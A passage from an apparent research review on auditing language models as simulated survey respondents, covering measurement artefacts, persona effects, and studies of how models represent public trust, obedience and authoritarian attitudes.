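The mean doesn't show the most important error. In the survey, 30% of people have no confidence at all in parliament, compared with 5% in the model's answers, so the model leaves out most of the most alienated part of the public. A model that kept many of these people and added more people with high confidence could have the same mean of 2.47. The even split is closer to the survey than the model is on both distance measures, although it uses no information about parliament. An auditor who reported only the model's distance of 0.28 might miss how poor that result is.

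Other measures can rank models differently. Many papers use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model either for putting weight on answers that people almost never give or for putting almost no weight on answers that people do give, depending on the direction of the calculation. Libovický found a correlation of only 0.47 between this measure and the squared difference in means, with correlations for individual models ranging from 0.28 to 0.83.

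None of these measures shows whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared two ways of making a small model answer like particular groups in the World Values Survey. Further training on online forum posts matched people's answers to individual questions better, but giving the model personas reproduced the correlations between answers slightly better. Neither method came close to the human correlations.

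### Why a model can seem close to a group it knows nothing about

Many models produce something close to the even split in the example. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed this by testing 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income, and people's answers are much more evenly split on some than on others. For example, Americans split almost equally by sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

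The models' answers showed little of this variation. Much of the apparent difference between models came from a preference for the letter A, which was strongest in small models. To remove this effect, the researchers showed each question with its options in many orders, usually every possible one, and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then almost perfectly even across the options, whatever the question or the size of the model.

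Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but on average they were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Suppose an auditor asks which of two groups is better represented by a model that always splits its answers evenly across the four options. One group answers the parliament question as in the table, with 5, 25, 40 and 30%. A more alienated group answers 2, 8, 20 and 70%. The model's total variation distance is 0.20 from the first group and 0.45 from the second. It would seem to represent moderate critics of parliament fairly well and the most distrustful poorly, even though its answers would be the same whatever either group thought.

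Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a US state's answers were spread, the closer every model seemed to that state's population. They found the same pattern with about 1,500 American opinion questions and 60 demographic groups, and with about 2,300 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey covering 60 national populations.

This casts doubt on some earlier conclusions about whose opinions models hold. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models best matched lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and poorly matched widowed people and those over 65. In those surveys, the well-matched groups gave the most evenly spread answers among income, political and religious groups, while the widowed and the over-65s gave the least evenly spread answers among marital-status and age groups.

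Answers split evenly across the options can look like a political lean, as can answers close to the international average. In the parliament example, an even split has a level shift of 0.52, slightly more than the model's. If the public were as trusting as this one is distrustful, the same even split would have a shift of −0.52.

The finding holds only partly for newer models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human answers. A model scored 100 if it matched the human answers perfectly and 0 if it did no better than predicting an even split among the options. The researchers asked tuned models to state percentages and used letter probabilities only for base models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, so its error was about 59% as large as that of an even split. Ten models scored below zero. Stronger models released since then probably do better,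 because scores closely tracked performance on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning helped most where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as opinion became more divided and disappeared at about 0.8 on an evenness scale where 1 is an even split. The parliament answers in the table score 0.88, so tuned models would tend to do worse than base models on a similarly divided public. Some of the difference may come from the change in method, since the base models didn't state percentages.

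Other tuned models have the opposite fault of answering too uniformly. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports that the number of groups GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to match rose as human answers became more evenly spread. GPT-4o mini's 20 identical answers in the study by Gong and colleagues fit the same pattern. A model like this will seem closest to groups whose members mostly agree. With either fault, the apparent match depends on how evenly a group's answers are spread as well as on what its members think. The auditor should therefore report how evenly each group divides and whether the model matches that group better than an even split would.

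### Artefacts that look like attitudes

The World Values Survey's confidence questions list the most trusting answer first. A model that prefers A, or whichever option comes first, will therefore seem to trust every institution, and one that prefers the last option will seem to trust none. Kang reports that Jens Rupprecht and colleagues tested 18 models on the survey's questions and found that almost all leaned towards the last option.

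Order effects are smaller in many recent models but haven't gone away. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small effects, except in GPT-5 mini, which moved up to 23 points towards the last option on yes/no questions and 16 points towards the first when it restated its view freely. The number of options also matters. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched American opinion much less well on two-point scales than on scales with four or more points.

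A separate problem is that people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, by about 10% according to an estimate cited by Braun (2025) in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Braun tested five models by rewording neutral choices, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, as yes/no questions. In English, all five models chose the second option, now expressed as "no", 31% to 203% more often after the rewording. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

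Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but the counts seem to fit better with models rejecting whatever statement the question contains. GPT-4o picked the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version. To be consistent, it had to answer "no" just as often when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. The neutral version may instead have inflated the first option because it came first.

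The tasks all used legal texts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to political questions. But the direction matters, because a model that tends to reject statements would score low on an authoritarianism scale that consists mainly of statements to agree with, and so look anti-authoritarian. The tendency also varies by model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes some models as strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no", including current tuned and reasoning models.

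A model's refusals can distort results just as people's refusals to talk to pollsters do. Suppose 40 of 100 synthetic respondents would express confidence in the government, but the model refuses to give half of the 60 critical answers. If the auditor drops the refusals, measured confidence rises from 40% to 57%. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to 79% of the questions that asked for a forecast, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Gemini refused most often in Arabic, and to a lesser extent in Russian and Hindi. An average of its remaining answers may therefore leave out the questions that matter most for studying authoritarian rule.

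Researchers save money by generating many respondents in one call, but this creates a subtler artefact because the model produces each person's answers with the previous people's answers in its context. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) tested the effect with 2,000 profiles from 20 countries in the European Social Survey. Two models answered 19 questions for the same people, both one person at a time and ten at a time.

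With ten people per call instead of one, the average error in the correlations between answers rose by 48–58% for Qwen and by 114–127% for Llama. Most of the increase came from the models exaggerating the correlations. The average strength of a correlation was 0.19 among real respondents. In both models it was about 0.36 with one person per call, and with ten it rose to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama.

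Robinson then tested whether earlier answers were responsible. The models received ten identical profiles, with answers about trust in parliament and the judiciary already filled in for the first nine people, and generated only the tenth person's answers. In one version, people with high trust in parliament also had high trust in the judiciary. In another, the same numbers were paired the opposite way, so people with high trust in parliament had low trust in the judiciary. Across many repetitions, the correlation between the two kinds of trust in the generated answers fell from 0.99 to −0.65 for Qwen, and from 0.73 to 0.04 for Llama. Since only the pairing had changed, the earlier answers must have caused the difference.

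Simulated respondents generated in a batch can thus appear to trust or distrust institutions in general, a tendency that is weak in the real public. Checking one question at a time won't reveal this, because answers to single questions were slightly more accurate with ten people per call than with one. An auditor who needs only the share of people who trust parliament might reasonably use batches, but one who studies how different forms of trust correlate should generate each person separately and still expect the correlations to be exaggerated.

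### Controls for a sound audit

Reversing the options in half of the calls largely cancels a model's preference for the first or last option listed. An auditor could run all 24 possible orders of four options, but reversal stays closer to the survey, because no human respondent saw "none at all" between "a great deal" and "quite a lot". The auditor should publish the result for each order as well as the average, because an average of 50% could come from a model that puts confidence at 90% in one order and 10% in the other.

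Paraphrasing a question shows whether the result depends on its wording. The survey's exact wording should provide the main estimate, but the auditor can write several alternatives in advance, including some that reverse the statement. If the level shift is 0.49 with the original wording but ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 across the others, the audit can't support a claim about the model's general lean. Question order needs the same check when one call contains a whole questionnaire. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), shuffling the questions reduced the average error from 16.8 to 14.8 points but didn't reverse the direction of any bias.

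Synthetic respondents should also be more accurate than a simple prediction. In Greece, assuming that 29.3% of every age group has confidence in parliament gives an error of 15.5 points for people aged 18 to 24. A synthetic sample of young Greeks is useful only if its error is smaller. Doudkin made a similar comparison for three American subgroups with unpublished figures. Using the national figures for each subgroup gave an average error of 7 points, and neither the personas nor direct questions about the population were more accurate.

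A statistical model that predicts answers from age, education, party and similar traits is a tougher benchmark. Ahnert and colleagues trained one on part of the human data. They used its accuracy on the rest as a realistic ceiling and randomly shuffled human answers as the floor. A ceiling is necessary because some people are unpredictable. For example, a few respondents in their American data called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans but voted for the other party's candidate.

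Finally, the auditor should separate questions whose results were published before the model's training ended from those whose results came out later. If the model is accurate on the older questions but not the newer ones, that suggests it memorized the older results. Ahnert and colleagues used the 2025 German election this way, since the training data for several of their models predated it. Companies don't always say when training ended, so results published after a model's release are the safest choice, as long as the model can't search the web.

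Errors on newer questions can also come from changes in opinion since the training data ended. To check for this, the auditor can score the last published survey as if it were a prediction of the new figure. If its error is as large as the model's and in the same direction, outdated information is enough to explain the model's error.

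## Checking simulated respondents: trust, obedience and political voice

When Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer a survey using descriptions of Europeans, the simulated respondents value obedience less than real people do but are more likely to think the political system gives them a say. A general bias in favour of institutions should have raised both. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) based this comparison on 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries.

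The researchers turned each respondent's survey answers into a persona with 31 traits. These were the person's country, nine circumstances such as age, education and income, and 21 personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Both models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person, one question per call. Because each persona was based on a real person, the researchers could check each synthetic answer against what that person had told the interviewer.

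### Less deference, more political voice

Two of the 15 questions measure deference to authority. Respondents say how far they agree that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, and that what their country needs most is loyalty towards its leaders. On obedience, both models understated agreement by roughly half a standard deviation (the level shift was −0.41 for Gemini and −0.58 for GPT-5-mini). On loyalty, Gemini's synthetic Europeans agreed much less than real ones (−0.81), while GPT-5-mini's were about right on average (−0.09).

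A tendency to reject statements, or to favour one end of the list of answers, can't by itself explain these results. Both models shifted the other way on a third question with the same format and scale, about whether the government should reduce differences in income. They agreed with that statement more than people did, by 0.48 and 0.47, so the content of the statements must matter too.

The synthetic respondents were more confident than real people that the political system lets people like them have a say (+0.38 for Gemini, +0.47 for GPT-5-mini). They were also more confident in their own ability to take part in politics (+0.62 and +0.53).

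The starkest error is that the synthetic sample almost entirely leaves out people who don't care about politics. Among real respondents, 20.1% were "not at all" interested in it and another 35% were hardly interested. Only 0.1% of synthetic respondents were "not at all" interested. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of its personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of real respondents. The survey itself may undercount uninterested people, who are probably less willing to sit through an interview. A synthetic electorate with so few of them would be of little use for studying why people don't vote.

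The study has no questions about confidence in parliament, the courts, the police or the government, so its question about having a say is the closest it comes to measuring institutional trust. The simulated respondents' optimism might reflect faith in the political system, or just a tendency to choose middle answers. Gemini gave the same answer for 51% of its personas and GPT-5-mini for 57%, while 35% of people chose the most popular human answer.

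This was one of the better questions for comparing groups. Suchecki and Florès used the human data to estimate the typical answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated more strongly with these typical answers (0.64 for Gemini and 0.60 for GPT-5-mini) than individual people's answers did (0.45), because people who share a profile still differ. A researcher could therefore learn from the models roughly which kinds of Europeans feel heard, but would overestimate how heard they feel.

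Both models are small and now old, and stronger ones may do better. More reasoning may not be enough, though, since Suchecki and Florès cite a Pew Research Center test from September 2026 that found similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Suchecki and Florès wrote all their prompts in English, told the model to play a "consumer", and always listed the options in the same order. Their averages weight every country equally, so they don't describe the European population as a whole.

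### How one trait makes a persona authoritarian

An average can hide large errors for particular kinds of people. To look for these, Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the spread in answers the persona accounts for, setting the total spread of real people's answers at 1. On obedience, the persona's 31 traits account for 0.23 among real people and 1.22 in both models' answers, more than five times as much. A figure above 1 means that the traits alone make synthetic answers vary more than real people's answers vary for all reasons combined, including upbringing, mood and misread questions. On loyalty to leaders, the traits account for 0.16 among real people, 0.72 in Gemini's answers and 0.83 in GPT-5-mini's.

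Much of this comes from one line of the persona, which records how important "doing what is told and following rules" is to the respondent. On obedience, that line contributes 0.82 to the spread of GPT-5-mini's answers and 0.48 to Gemini's, but only 0.02 among real people. The line nearly repeats the question, and the models respond as if the line implied the answer. Real people can follow the rules at work and still want children who argue back. Country is the best predictor of a real respondent's view on obedience, but it isn't among the top three predictors of GPT-5-mini's answers.

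By contrast, no value in the persona closely resembles the question about having a say. On that question, both models' answers depended mainly on country, income and education, as people's answers do, and GPT-5-mini's personas produced almost exactly as much spread as real people's traits (0.19 against 0.20). But similar wording is only part of the explanation. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's personas produced seven times as much spread as real people's traits, and it came mainly from country and how people felt about their income.

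The layout of the prompt may have added to the problem. The 21 values always came last, right before the question. The researchers had also shortened the survey's description of each value to a few words, which may have made the resemblance to some questions more obvious.

Combining these figures with the level shifts shows roughly who is misrepresented. The table compares a profile one standard deviation more deferential than average with one that is one standard deviation less deferential, ranked by each source's own answers. The numbers are distances from the human average, in human standard deviations.

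| Question | Profile | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | More deferential | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Obedience | Less deferential | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Loyalty to leaders | More deferential | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Loyalty to leaders | Less deferential | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

On obedience, the deferential profiles are about right or slightly too deferential, while the others reject obedience about three times as strongly as their real counterparts. A model can therefore understate authoritarian attitudes on average and still exaggerate them in some profiles. GPT-5-mini's loyalty answers show that a small average error can hide large errors in individual profiles. The level shift is only −0.09, but both profiles lie more than twice as far from the human average as they should.

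Moving every answer up by the same amount wouldn't fix this. After Suchecki and Florès removed the average shift, both models were still further from the typical answers on obedience and loyalty than individual people were. On most other questions, the same adjustment brought the models closer to the typical answers than individual people were.

The results also depend heavily on which traits a researcher includes. In a follow-up with 1,000 personas, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three traits that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. For loyalty, these were following rules, wanting a strong government and following tradition. The variation explained by the remaining traits fell to about a tenth of its previous level, and the share of personas giving the most common answer rose by more than 22 points. A researcher who builds personas only from age, sex, education and income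 might therefore find near-consensus on loyalty to leaders, but a deep divide after adding values. Neither result would be much evidence of how Europeans actually divide.

### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

Synthetic respondents are also more consistent across questions than people are. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent patterns it takes to describe the answers to all 15 questions. The number would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

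Each model answered every question in a separate call, so batching can't have caused the excess consistency. More likely, a few values in the persona influence the answers to many questions. For example, a persona that stresses equal treatment produces answers in favour of redistribution and immigration, and kinder answers about other people. Suchecki and Florès point to a similar pattern in a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt, who simulated professional philosophers.

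A model that overstates how closely attitudes are related is likely to produce too few people with mixed views, such as the many Greeks who support democracy but distrust parliament, even if it gets the share of people giving each answer right.

The personas also don't reproduce the answers of the individuals they are based on. The correlation between a synthetic answer and the matched person's answer averaged 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for a simple regression trained on human answers using the same 31 traits. Asking again doesn't help much, since GPT-5-mini repeated its answer about 70% of the time and the remaining variation was only 12% as large as the individual differences it failed to capture.

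More detailed personas may not solve this. In 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, reviewed by Suchecki and Florès, models given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic traits.

### Confidence in Chilean institutions

The most direct evidence on confidence in named public bodies comes from Chile. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) simulated 1,482 people interviewed face to face in August and September 2024 by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean research centre. Ten of the study's 16 questions concerned confidence in institutions, including Congress, the courts, the police, the armed forces and the press. The researchers report accuracy above 0.90 on trust questions.

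Only one of the ten questions reached that level. On confidence in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all had an accuracy of 0.940 and a precision of 0.883, and their scores on the other two measures were also identical. Three different models are unlikely to make the same number of each kind of mistake if each is assessing Chileans individually.

The models would get identical scores if they all gave the same single answer for everybody. Suppose 94% of people have little or no confidence in political parties, and a model gives that answer for all of them. It is right 94% of the time. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given answer that are correct, and the score here averages the precision for each answer, weighted by how common that answer is among people. "Low confidence" has a precision of 0.94 and a weight of 0.94. "High confidence", which the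 model never predicts, counts as zero. The average is 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.884, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

The two GPT models' scores for Congress fit the same pattern, because their accuracy was 0.893, and 0.893 squared is 0.797, exactly the precision the paper reports. Llama and Qwen 2.5 evidently varied their answers about Congress and were less accurate, at 0.822 and 0.777. So on this question, always giving the majority answer would have been more accurate than trying to predict which Chileans disagreed with it.

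The best accuracies for the courts, television and the government were around 0.82. Giving everyone the same answer might have scored higher or lower, but the paper doesn't publish the human shares needed to check. The church, the armed forces, the police, the press and radio don't appear in its list of the 15 best combinations of model and question, possibly because Chileans are more divided about them, so a model would gain less by giving everyone the same answer.

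González-Bustamante and colleagues don't report whether the models overstated or understated confidence in any institution, but the scores for parties suggest that they understated it there. If most real respondents distrusted parties, as they almost certainly did, the models made practically every synthetic Chilean distrust them too. The models would then have understated confidence in parties by about six points, and the GPT models would have understated confidence in Congress by about eleven. A strong pro-institutional bias would have made them overstate confidence instead. For at least these two widely disliked institutions, the models seem to have reproduced the public's distrust.

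Support for democracy was harder to simulate. Respondents could say that democracy is always preferable, that an authoritarian regime is sometimes preferable, or that the two are the same. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower on this question than on one about the country's economy, and the economy score was itself among the weaker results. The direction of this error is also unpublished.

### Who trusts, and whether a lookup table would know

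The Chilean scores are hard to interpret because they are not compared with a simple prediction. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a July benchmark by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), includes such a comparison, but for few questions about institutions. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama) answered ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries.

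The main baseline was a lookup table. The researchers used half of the real respondents to find the most common answer among people with the same traits, then used those answers to predict what the other half would say. In the United States, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and none of the four models did better. On the international questions, it was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for models giving a single answer.

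The American questions include one on confidence in banks and financial institutions. Real Americans' confidence in them hardly depends on politics. Across seven groups from very liberal to very conservative, the share with a great deal of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24%, and political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in answers. In the models' answers, political views explained up to 67% of the variation, so a synthetic survey would show a large political divide over banks that barely exists among real Americans.

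Three of the international questions ask how much corruption there is in the country, how many state authorities are involved in it, and how many business executives are. Chen and colleagues don't publish the average answers, so it's unclear whether the models overstated or understated how corrupt people think their governments are. They report that Sonnet exaggerated differences between groups in at least 31 of 32 combinations of question and trait, so the exaggeration must extend to the corruption questions.

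Errors of this kind can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues checked whether a researcher using simulated answers would correctly identify the group that holds a view most strongly. With Sonnet's single answers, the researcher would pick the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the simulation showed a 74-point gap between education groups, when the real gap was under 5 points.

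Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku in both surveys, and the larger Llama usually exaggerated more than the smaller one. This weakens the objection that Suchecki and Florès found caricatures only because they tested small models. But none of the four is among today's strongest models, so the trend may not hold for those.

### Strong leaders and respect for authority

Taday Morocho and colleagues found that their American personas did not improve the overall match with the World Values Survey. Their questions included several about power, covering a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, rule by experts, government under religious law, the fairness of vote counts, and whether people like the respondent have a say in what the government does.

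They measured how often each synthetic answer matched a real person's, which doesn't show whether synthetic Americans were keener on strong leaders than real ones. The measure also misses how far off the wrong answers are, as their results for confidence in the United Nations show. With personas, both models picked the exact human answer more often. Qwen's answers also moved closer to people's on average, but Llama's did not, so Llama's wrong answers must have been further off on average than before.

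Across all 31 questions, Llama with personas matched Black Americans' answers 34% of the time and Qwen 37%, compared with 37% and 41% for white Americans. Random guessing would have matched about 27%. A researcher who used these models to compare the two groups' confidence in institutions would have less accurate data on Black Americans.

Their questions don't include the World Values Survey item on whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The closest is the European question about obedience, where both models' estimates were too low. But that question is about raising children, and people who want obedient children may not want more respect for officials.

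### Differences between countries

Chen and colleagues' lookup table beat the models by far more on the 63-country questions than on the American ones, partly because longer answer scales, such as ten-point ones, leave more room for error. Another likely reason is that the models have limited information about particular countries. Discussing their own results, González-Bustamante and colleagues warn, citing a 2024 paper by Qu and Wang, that training data may contain too little about local conditions and ways of speaking, which distorts the picture of some regions.

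They also cite a study by Shrestha and colleagues, in which GPT-4 answered policy surveys for several cultures. It matched people reasonably well overall, but its errors leaned systematically positive, and its accuracy varied by culture. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5.4 understated trust in China, so the direction of a model's errors can vary by country.

Telling the model where a person lives matters. Suchecki and Florès describe work by C. Wang, who used the same round of the European Social Survey. The median correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03 when the persona didn't include a country and 0.52 when it did. Individual answers were almost impossible to recover either way.

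The country label can also have too much influence, as Chae, Choi and colleagues found in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (September 2026). They had four open models simulate 300 people in each of six countries, including India, Kenya and Germany, and answer six World Values Survey questions. They then compared the differences between the simulated countries with those between the real ones, counting the real differences as 100%.

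When the persona gave only the country where someone was born and lived, the simulated differences between countries were 184% to 461% as large as the real ones. This is caricature, which reduces each country to its most distinctive features. With long personas that drew beliefs, personality and lifestyle from a fixed list, the differences were only 14% to 28% as large as the real ones. The countries looked nearly alike, which researchers call flattening. The list was the same for every country, so the personas probably removed some of the national differences.

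Simulated populations that flattened the differences between countries often scored best on standard tests. The long personas came closest to the real national answers in six of eight comparisons on a common distance measure, but they flattened the differences most in all eight. A researcher who chose a prompt by that measure could easily pick the one that shows the least disagreement between Kenyans and Germans.

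These results help explain an apparent conflict between the other studies. Chen and colleagues gave the models five traits, including country, and found that the models exaggerated national differences. Suchecki and Florès used 31 traits, including country, and found that country affected GPT-5-mini's answers less than it affected people's. Models seem to rely on whatever traits the persona includes, and to rely on country most when there are few others.

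Chae and colleagues measured the size of these differences but not their direction. If two countries swapped levels of trust, the score would stay the same.

### Whether the errors share a direction

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that language models have a consistent social or political lean. According to Suchecki and Florès's summary, the paper describes a "machine bias" in which a model's answers on any one topic are strongly skewed and vary too little, but the direction of the skew changes unpredictably from topic to topic.

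The European results only partly support this. Gemini and GPT-5-mini erred in the same direction on 12 of 15 questions, whereas random errors would agree on seven or eight. Most of the shared errors make the synthetic respondents more interested in politics, more worried about the climate, more open to immigrants, less religious and less deferential than real Europeans. Suchecki and Florès suggest that models may favour socially desirable answers, which training could encourage, but their data can't show whether it does.

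On trust in other people, however, the models missed the human average in opposite directions. Gemini was 0.56 standard deviations below it on whether most people can be trusted, and GPT-5-mini was 0.49 above it. Both models' answers varied more than people's on obedience and loyalty, so a model's answers are not always too alike, though they clearly were on political interest.

The evidence from simulated respondents suggests a partly shared liberal and politically engaged lean, with large exceptions, rather than deference to authority. The belief that the system listens to people fits the hypothesis of a pro-institutional push, but the low scores on obedience and loyalty count against it. The hypothesis makes its most direct prediction about confidence in parliaments, courts and police, but these studies don't report whether models overstate or understate that confidence.

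In the table, "average = 0" marks questions for which the model figure is a level shift, with Gemini first and GPT-5-mini second.

| Item | Human figure | Model figure | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country needs loyalty to its leaders | Average = 0 | −0.81, −0.09 | Too little deference | Suchecki and Florès |
| Children should learn obedience | Average = 0 | −0.41, −0.58 | Too little deference | Suchecki and Florès |
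| Political system gives people like you a say | Average = 0 | +0.38, +0.47 | Too optimistic | Suchecki and Florès |
| Confident in own ability to take part in politics | Average = 0 | +0.62, +0.53 | Too confident | Suchecki and Florès |
| Not at all interested in politics | 20.1% | 0.1% | Too engaged | Suchecki and Florès |
| Most people can be trusted | Average = 0 | −0.56, +0.49 | Opposite in the two models | Suchecki and Florès |
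| Confidence in political parties, Chile | Shares not published | 94% accuracy | Not published; probably slightly too low | González-Bustamante and colleagues |
| Democracy always preferable, Chile | Shares not published | 18 points below the score for the economy | Not published | González-Bustamante and colleagues |
| Confidence in banks, United States | Politics explains 1.5% of variation | Up to 67% | Average not published; political divide exaggerated | Chen and colleagues |
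| State authorities involved in corruption, 63 countries | Not published | Not published | Not published | Chen and colleagues |
| Strong leader who ignores parliament, United States | Not published | Not published | Not published | Taday Morocho and colleagues |

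## Checking the answers a model gives for itself about democracy and strong leaders

When models are asked for their own views, rather than to play a persona or predict a public's answers, they generally endorse democracy and seem more liberal than most people. Hakimov, Rohner and Boboshin measured this gap in *Chatbots' Soft Power* (2025), using questions from the World Values Survey. According to Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik's summary, ChatGPT was often 35–60% more liberal than the median respondent. DeepSeek also supported democracy in principle, but it was more accepting of strong leaders and rejected military rule less categorically. The percentages depend on how the study scored the answers, so they aren't comparable with a level shift.

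A gap like this isn't an error in itself. It matters mainly if a model's questionnaire answers carry over into what it writes for users, and there is little evidence that they do.

### What an authoritarianism scale measures

Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism scale combines three attitudes. Aggression is support for harming people when a proper authority approves of it. Submission is a general willingness to believe and obey those in charge, and conventionalism is a strong commitment to traditional norms. Despite its name, the scale doesn't measure support for right-wing parties.

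Some newer questionnaires score the three parts separately. These sample statements come from one by Philip Dunwoody and Friedrich Funke.

| Part | Authoritarian if you agree | Authoritarian if you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | "Strong punishments are necessary in order to send a message." | "Police should avoid using violence against suspects." |
| Submission | "Our leaders know what is best for us." | "Questioning the motives of those in power is healthy for society." |
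| Conventionalism | "People should respect social norms." | "Traditions interfere with progress." |

Mixing the two kinds of statement keeps people who agree with everything from getting a high score. Only submission closely matches deference to authority, so somebody who loves tradition, wants harsh sentences and distrusts every politician could still get a high total.

### Seventeen models and four ways of asking

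In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) used English prompts to test 17 models from the United States, Europe, China and Russia. Their benchmark, published in June, uses 354 statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. Its four parts get progressively closer to how people ordinarily use models.

In the closed format, the model picks a point on an agreement scale. In the open format, it reasons about the same statement in its own words, and the answer counts as authoritarian only if three judge models all classify it that way. In the third part, the model chooses among five courses of action in each of 120 short scenarios. Finally, the models write texts for 1,000 realistic political prompts, such as a request for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics, and another judge model checks whether the texts express any of the three attitudes without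 enough criticism.

The table shows how often ten of the models gave submissive answers, in percent.

| Model | Origin | Closed | Open | Scenarios | Realistic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 13.7 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 15.3 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Large | EU | 18.2 | 4.1 | 17.5 | 2.7 |
| EuroLLM 9B | EU | 37.8 | 26.3 | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| GigaChat 20B | Russia | 34.3 | 88.2 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
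| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Russia | 42.0 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 19.3 | 24.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | US | 10.8 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 14.3 | 13.3 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | US | 22.5 | 29.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Random choice | – | 45.2 | – | 40.0 | – |

Models often agreed with authoritarian statements on the closed scales but seldom expressed such views in realistic writing. Counting all three attitudes, the highest rate in the realistic texts was 7.7%. One reason may be that writing a policy statement gives a model fewer chances to express a view on obedience than answering a question about it. But when Einwiller and colleagues looked separately at 115 riskier prompts, on subjects such as corporal punishment and racism, they found no consistent increase in such views across models.

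The closed rates are less alarming than they look. On submission, all 17 models scored below the rate random choice would produce. Einwiller and colleagues argue that the rates should instead be compared with zero, because a non-authoritarian respondent would reject every authoritarian statement. But few people would score zero. Some of the 15 questionnaires measure related traits, such as rigidity or a desire for security, so a model's answer counts as authoritarian if it says that it checks the stove before leaving home or that society should be safer for ordinary people. The benchmark has no human comparison group, so its rates can't show whether models are more or less authoritarian than the public.

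The pattern was different in the scenarios, where models rarely chose submissive actions but chose aggressive ones 28% to 55% of the time, compared with 40% for random choice. All 40 scenarios on aggression come from four statements, about law and order, a strong chancellor, the death penalty and the rights of radicals. The results may therefore depend heavily on models' views about crime.

### Whether questionnaires predict what a model writes

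Across 14 models, the rate of authoritarian answers on the closed scales had almost no correlation (0.01) with the rate in realistic texts. The correlation with realistic texts was 0.65 for open answers and 0.56 for scenarios. An auditor who ranked models by their closed answers would therefore learn almost nothing about which ones write the most authoritarian text, but open answers would be a moderately good guide.

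These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.61 for closed answers and from 0.02 to 0.91 for open ones, so the advantage of open answers is likely but not certain. Much of that advantage may depend on Grok 4.1, EuroLLM and GigaChat, which had the three highest rates of authoritarian open answers and wrote the most submissive texts.

The open rates are imprecise because the judge models catch only 38% of the answers that human annotators would label authoritarian. They also wrongly flag 3% of the rest. To correct for these errors, Einwiller and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share flagged, then divide by the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate. If the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the estimate is (10 − 3) / (38 − 3), or 20%. Each point of noise in the flagged share therefore becomes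 almost three points in the estimate. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 24.9% for submission has an interval from 0 to 67.9%.

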